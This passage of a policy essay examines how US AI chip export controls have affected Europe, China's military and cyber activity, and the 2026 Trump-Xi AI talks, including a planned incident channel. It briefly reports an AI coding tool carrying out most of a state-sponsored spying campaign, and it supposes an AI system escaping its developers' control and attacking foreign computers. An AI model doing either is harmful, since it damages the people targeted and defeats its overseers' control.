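A month later, in February 2025, the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. It set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and the plans have grown since. The Diffusion Rule cannot have been the main reason, because the Union was already financing smaller AI centres in 2024, and many European politicians worried about relying on American cloud companies. But the rule gave them a concrete example of the risks of that reliance.

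Europe has not joined China against the United States. The gigafactories will probably run mostly on American chips, and in a trade deal of August 2025 the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of them. Levy and Thompson found a similar pattern among sea powers, whose customers tended to work with the leader. A bidder may therefore be able to keep its allies as long as it keeps supplying them. The latest rule also hurts other countries, though. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled within weeks of the rule's publication, and much of the rented computing was outside both the United States and China.

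### Looking for the four marks

China is building up its military, but US chip controls do not seem to have started the buildup. China's official military budget grew by 7.1 per cent in 2022, the year of the first controls, and by 7.2 per cent in each of the next three years. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 400 nuclear warheads in 2022 and more than 600 by the middle of 2024, but satellite images had already revealed new fields of missile silos in 2021, before the controls. Official budgets leave out some military spending, and outsiders cannot measure how much computing the Chinese armed forces use for AI, so the controls could have had effects that these figures miss.

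Cyber operations are even harder to attribute to US export controls. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found cyber power especially destabilising in their war games. But Chinese hackers were attacking American targets long before the controls began in 2022, and no evidence links this campaign to them.

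The clearest sign of broken trust is that China now turns down chips it used to buy. Chinese companies bought large numbers of H20 chips in 2024. After Washington lifted its ban on them in July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned whether the chips were safe and discouraged companies from ordering them. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that licensed chips were still not moving in September 2026. Lifting the ban therefore did not restore the trade. China's wish to protect Huawei from competition would explain the refusals equally well, and the two motives support each other because a government that expects the supply to end has more reason to develop a replacement.

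Damage to institutions has been limited, and no state has left a treaty over chips. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as a rival to Western AI safety institutes and an attempt to let Beijing set the rules. But a new body need not weaken existing ones, and there was no established world body on AI. American opposition may be a larger obstacle to common rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen in November 2026 that regulation could hamper innovation. His objection applies to regulation in general as well as to China's proposals.

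It is too early to tell whether hostility between the US and China has become entrenched, meaning that it would outlast its cause. The controls survived the change from Biden to Trump, but they may have done so because the American wish to stay ahead of China in AI survived too. The contest would have to end for good before anyone could tell whether officials on both sides would go on treating each other as enemies out of habit.

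### Talks that survived the chip war

The two governments have also begun to cooperate on AI. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They signed nothing on AI at the May meeting, but in September they agreed to hold a regular AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

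If an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked foreign computers, a quick warning through such a channel could keep the victim from mistaking the accident for an act of war. Under MAIM, a state could also use the channel to deny sabotaging a rival's failed training run, though the rival might not believe it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it created because they could keep disputes from escalating.

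In Shenzhen the two sides said more about AI than they put in writing. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. It does not mention the "minimum guardrails" for AI safety that, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the two leaders agreed to establish. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

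| Subject | What is in writing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue | Agreement to hold it, with the next exchange due in November 2026 | Any commitment to act on what the two sides discuss |
| Incident channel | Agreement to create it | Who will staff it, what counts as an incident and what follows an alert |
| Military crisis communication | Agreement to conclude a memorandum | The published memorandum |
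| Humans in military decisions | Xi's general statement about human control | A joint text that mentions military AI |
| Guardrails | Nothing | Any description of what they are |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, published two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, describes the gaps in the incident channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the Dialogue as planned for that month. Unwritten understandings can be useful because each leader can try them without having to defend a text at home. But a later government can deny that they existed, and nobody can check whether a state has kept an unpublished promise.

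Observers also disagree about China's motives. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* describes a government with economic troubles that wants to gain time by delaying new tariffs and export controls. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants agreements it can break while the Americans obey them. American motives are mixed as well. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

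Whatever the motives for the talks, they count against the prediction that pressure over AI quickly destroys cooperation. China agreed to the AI Dialogue after almost four years of chip controls. Washington announced its latest restriction three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, but Xi went ahead with the meeting and stayed in the Dialogue. Both governments have so far remained willing to talk despite the denial of chips, though a stalled bid for control might cause far more anger.

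China may have tolerated the chip controls partly because it hoped to keep an American arms package for Taiwan on hold. The package, worth more than $14 billion, was still waiting for White House approval in September 2026, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), and Trump had called such sales a good negotiating chip. Earlier arms sales to Taiwan had led China to suspend talks on nuclear weapons in July 2024. If the White House approves the package and China then walks out of the AI Dialogue, the walkout will be better evidence about the dispute over Taiwan than about the contest over AI.
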